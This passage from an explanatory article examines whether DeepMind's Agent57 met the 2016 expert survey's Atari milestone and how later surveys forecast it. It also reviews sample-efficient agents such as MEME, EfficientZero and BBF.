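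Fan considers an agent superhuman only if it also learns as efficiently as people do, and thinks training should be limited to 200 million frames (about 38 days of play). The survey set no such limit for this milestone, although it wrote limits into others. One required AI to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, which Alexander puts at about 50,000 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Another gave the AI less than ten minutes to match a novice at a randomly selected computer game, and the second Atari question allowed 20 minutes of training.

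The one-year limit in the definition of "feasible" applies to the laboratory's time rather than to game time. Agent57's 256 actors each ran about 260 steps per second. If a step means one frame, together they played 41 years of Skiing in two weeks. If it means one action, they took three or four days.

### The verdicts, and the size of the error

Grace gave her verdict on 1 April 2020, within days of the announcement. She went through the wording clause by clause, thought it "more likely than not" that the task was now feasible, and suggested waiting a few weeks in case somebody found a flaw. Zhang and colleagues listed the milestone as achieved in 2022, on the ground that Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark. Two of them, Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had written the 2016 survey with Grace, so three of its five authors have come down on the same side. (Dafoe was also working at DeepMind by 2022.)

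Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, marked the milestone as false. His test was whether an AI system had publicly passed it. Agent57 had been public for almost three years, so he must have read the requirement more strictly, though the post does not discuss the case. A table in Alexander's 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk* also shows the milestone as unmet, but describes it as beating "the best human Atari players". That verdict was fair for that task, since the world records were unbroken. The survey's task was easier, and on that one Grace and Zhang and colleagues have the better case.

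The choice affects how accurate the experts look. Levermore graded them with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). They scored 0.21 over the 32 milestones, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. He took their forecast for Atari as 10%, which adds 0.01 to the total if the milestone was unmet and 0.81 if it was met. Changing the verdict from unmet to met raises the average to between 0.23 and 0.24, most of the way to 0.25.

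If Agent57 counts, the milestone was reached at most 3.8 years after the survey. It was reached about five years before the published forecast of early 2025, six years before the median answer of 2026, and more than 13 years before the date of late 2033 that Zhang and colleagues calculated.

The forecast error was large but not extreme. The curve fitted to the fixed-probabilities group's median answers implies a 5% chance of the event happening within 3.8 years. The fixed-years group's curve implies 29%, though that group answered questions only about dates at least ten years away. Because the survey covered 32 milestones, a few surprises of this size were likely, and Grace advised against reading much into the first.

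If Agent57 does not count and no later agent has met the stricter standard, the respondents expected the milestone too soon rather than too late, since early 2025 and the middle of 2026 have both passed.

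## Later surveys, and agents that learn from two hours of play

In the summer of 2022, more than two years after DeepMind announced Agent57, the research group AI Impacts asked a new set of machine-learning specialists the Atari question. It asked the question again in October 2023. Both times, the respondents as a group still expected the milestone to be several years away.

### The forecasts after Agent57

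AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invited researchers who had published at either of the two conferences used for the 2016 survey, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each task received about 250 estimates in 2023, compared with 38 for Atari in 2016.

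The organisers kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, and made only small edits. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, for example, they added the word "initially" to the remark about Frostbite. So they knew that Frostbite was no longer an obstacle, but they did not mention in the question that an agent had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games.

According to Alexander, the median respondent in 2022 gave even odds that AI would beat professional testers at every Atari game by 2027, compared with 2026 in the first survey. For 2023, the organisers published the aggregate forecast for each task only as a dot on a chart, but the order of the dots gives a rough estimate. Atari comes after fine-tuning a language model, which respondents thought at least 50% likely by 2028, and it is not among the six tasks they expected to take more than ten years.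 The even-odds date was therefore probably between 2028 and 2033.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also compares the 2022 and 2023 answers, using only respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing. For Atari, the trimmed mean (the average after discarding the most extreme answers) moved 0.44 years later. The confidence interval runs from 2.67 years later to 1.80 years earlier, and the p-value is 0.70, so the shift could easily be chance. In the same table, the forecast for machines that outdo people at every task moved 12.49 years earlier.

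The even-odds date for Atari differed by 4.5 years between 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences and those who had not. This is by far the largest gap for any task, and the next largest, for telephone banking, is 1.3 years. The published table does not show which group's date was subtracted from the other's, so it is unclear which group expected the milestone later.

A few extreme answers may have contributed. The analysts counted "never" as 100 million years. If 10% of a group answers "never", the group's average curve cannot rise above 90%, and the other respondents must average about 56% before the whole group reaches 50%. Someone who took "all Atari games" literally might well have answered "never".

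### Why the milestone stayed in the future

Anyone who thought Agent57 had met the milestone should have answered "zero years", and the median of five years shows that most people did not. But half of the respondents could not give that answer, because under the fixed-years framing they could only give the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Answering 100% for all three is equally consistent with success in 2020 and success in nine years' time. The curve that the analysts fitted to such an answer could therefore put the milestone in the future even for a respondent who knew it was in the past.

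That does not explain the late median under the other framing. Many respondents may never have heard of Agent57, since most machine-learning researchers do not work on game-playing agents and the survey assigned its tasks at random. Or they may have known of it but read the question strictly, as covering hundreds of games or the best human players, in which case their forecasts were reasonable. They may also have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, so the question must mean something harder.

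Alexander found a way to test whether forecasts were too late because respondents suspected trick questions. ChatGPT came out a few months after the 2022 survey closed, and the judges he relied on credited it with five of the survey's milestones. Nobody had achieved these when the survey went out, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick. Yet their median forecasts for the five ranged from four to ten years, about as long as for the other milestones. Forecasts could therefore be years too late even without any suspicion of trick questions.

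Alexander suspects that people give whatever number of years sounds right for how hard a task seems, no matter when they are asked. The medians fit this suspicion. In Levermore's table of the 2016 answers, 15 of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly ten years. In Alexander's table for 2022, 16 have a median of exactly five years and six have a median of exactly ten. The five-year group contains both Atari milestones, along with folding laundry, assembling LEGO and winning the World Series of Poker. The poker forecast is hard to defend because the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, and all three judges agreed that it met the milestone.

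The Atari forecasts only partly fit this explanation. For the easier-sounding milestone, beating novices after 20 minutes of play, the median wait was five years in both 2016 and 2022, so the expected date slipped from 2021 to 2027. For beating professional testers at all games, the median wait fell from ten years to five, so the expected date slipped by only one year. People who had kept their 2016 view and missed the news about Agent57 would have given much the same answer.

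The data don't show whether respondents were unaware of Agent57 or read the question more strictly, because they weren't asked what they knew or which games they had in mind. Comparing reinforcement-learning researchers with everyone else would help, since those researchers were the most likely to know about Agent57. Some respondents were asked for their research area, but few of them would have both worked on reinforcement learning and received the Atari question. Either way, the later forecasts are weak evidence that Agent57 fell short, because the same respondents also predicted that the poker milestone was five years away.

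The 2023 survey appears to be the latest in the series with a forecast for Atari. At the start of 2026, the newest posts on the AI Impacts blog were a reanalysis of the 2023 data and an explanation of the survey's methods. A newer survey of AI researchers made the news in November 2026 because more than half of its respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

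### Twenty minutes against a novice

The second Atari milestone requires an AI to beat human novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of training. Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 actions for an agent that acts on every fourth frame.

It is hard to say whether any agent has done this, because researchers have a standard set of scores for the professional tester on all the games but no equivalent for novices. The 20-minute question also rules out game-specific knowledge, but its wording leaves unclear whether an agent may train on other games first. An agent that had mastered 56 games and then practised the 57th for 20 minutes might or might not qualify. A related question, about playing a randomly selected computer game after less than ten minutes, explicitly allows training on other games.

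Researchers who wanted agents to learn from less play have mostly used other tests. Some tried to reach Agent57's result with fewer frames. Others limited play to about two hours and tried to raise the scores.

### All 57 games in 75 days of play

In *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues started with Agent57 and looked for what slowed it down. Their agent, MEME, beat the human baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, compared with 41 years for Agent57.

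Agent57 learned slowly partly because of how it updated its estimates. To keep errors from compounding, agents of this kind usually take the value of the next situation from an older copy of the network, but then the effect of a reward spreads to the estimates for earlier situations only as fast as the copy is refreshed. MEME uses the current network instead. As a safeguard, it skips an update if the current estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away.

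MEME also learns more from each stretch of play, because it trains its whole family of policies on it, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. Some policies have far larger expected rewards than others, so MEME rescales their errors to keep the largest from dominating the shared network. That network is also deeper than Agent57's, and a separate part of it learns a smoothed version of the best policy. Without smoothing, when two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a tiny change in the estimates can abruptly switch the agent from one action to the other.

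MEME is further evidence that the 2020 result was not a fluke, although it came from the same laboratory and builds on the same design. But its 390 million frames are still about 900 times the tester's two hours of practice and nearly twice the 200 million that Fan considers a fair limit.

Human world records remain harder to beat. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Learnable Behavior Control* that their agent broke 24 of the 57 records within a billion frames.

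### The two-hour test

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced the two-hour limit in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. Their test, now called Atari 100k, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each game. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes, close to the tester's practice time. The limit applies only to play, and designers can train the agent on its recorded experience for as long as they like.

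The researchers chose the 26 games in the Atari 100k test partly because existing methods could make some progress in them. The games include Frostbite and Private Eye, but not Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround or Venture. A good result on the test is therefore no evidence of how an agent would do on most of the games that held up earlier agents.

**EfficientZero.** Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, adapted DeepMind's MuZero, which turns the screen into an internal summary, predicts how each possible action would change that summary, and searches through sequences of actions for the most promising one. It learns its model only from rewards, the values of situations and the results of its own searches. Two hours of play contain too little of that information, so EfficientZero makes three changes:

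- It trains the model to predict a summary that matches the summary of the screen that really came next. Every frame then provides a lesson, even if no points were scored.
- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps, not the exact step at which each reward arrives. A player can often see that the ball is going to get past the paddle without knowing in which frame it will happen.
- It corrects for the age of its experience. Old recordings show the results of worse play, so the agent relies on fewer of the recorded rewards and uses a fresh search with its current model to estimate what would follow.

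*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a descendant of DQN that does no planning. BBF has a much larger network than earlier agents of this type and makes eight updates for every action in the game. So much training on so little data would normally cause a network to fit its early experience too closely and then stop improving. To avoid this, BBF partly resets its network after every 40,000 updates, replacing the last layers with random values and moving the earlier layers halfway towards random ones. It keeps its recorded experience, so the network can quickly relearn from a larger and better collection than it had the first time.

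After each reset, BBF also gives little weight to distant rewards at first. Its discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the next 10,000 updates, which raises the weight of a reward 100 actions away from about 5% to 74%. The short horizon lets the network learn quickly at first, and the longer one then lets it improve further.

| | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean HNS | 194% | 225% |
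| Median HNS | 109% | 92% |
| Mean capped HNS | 63% | 69% |
| Games above the human baseline | 14 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Score in Frostbite (human baseline 4,335) | 296 | 2,385 |
| Score in Private Eye (human baseline 69,571) | 97 | 41 |

The capped figures here are calculated from the published scores for each game and show how far both agents are from the standard that Agent57 met. The high means come largely from a few games such as Breakout, where each agent's HNS was above 1,200%. Schwarzer and colleagues call BBF's performance human-level mainly because of its interquartile mean of about 105%, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. That is a sensible measure of typical performance, but it excludes the failure in Private Eye.

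In Frostbite, BBF reached an HNS of 54%, more than five times DQN's, with about one five-hundredth of the play. EfficientZero, which uses planning, reached only 5%. BBF still scored far less than the two researchers who had practised for no more than 20 minutes.

Neither result shows whether the 20-minute milestone has been met. BBF beat the professional tester in nearly half of the 26 games, and a novice would be easier to beat. But BBF had more than five times as much practice as the milestone allows.

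*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved on both agents, with a mean HNS of 243% and a median of 129% on the same 26 games. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used a single set of hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks, including Atari, robot simulations and Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer, had a mean HNS of about 125% on Atari 100k, lower than the scores of the more specialized agents.

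### Language models and real joysticks

*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose language models on Atari games and found that they scored well below human players. It gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic images of the game and had them choose each joystick action, without any training on the task. Such models can already recognise a ladder or a key and may have read the game's manual, which might help them learn quickly, but they often misjudged where things were on the screen, and this partly explains their low scores. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do. A stronger result would also raise a new problem for the survey's wording, since a model that has read strategy guides for Frostbite arguably has game-specific knowledge.

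In 2025 the game programmer John Carmack presented a system from his company, Keen Technologies, that plays on a physical console instead of an emulator. It sees the screen through a camera and moves the joystick with motors. An emulator normally waits for the agent to choose its next action, but a real console keeps running. The camera and motors add further delays, so the agent has to act on a slightly outdated picture. The professional tester also had to react in real time, but Agent57 and the Atari 100k agents did not.
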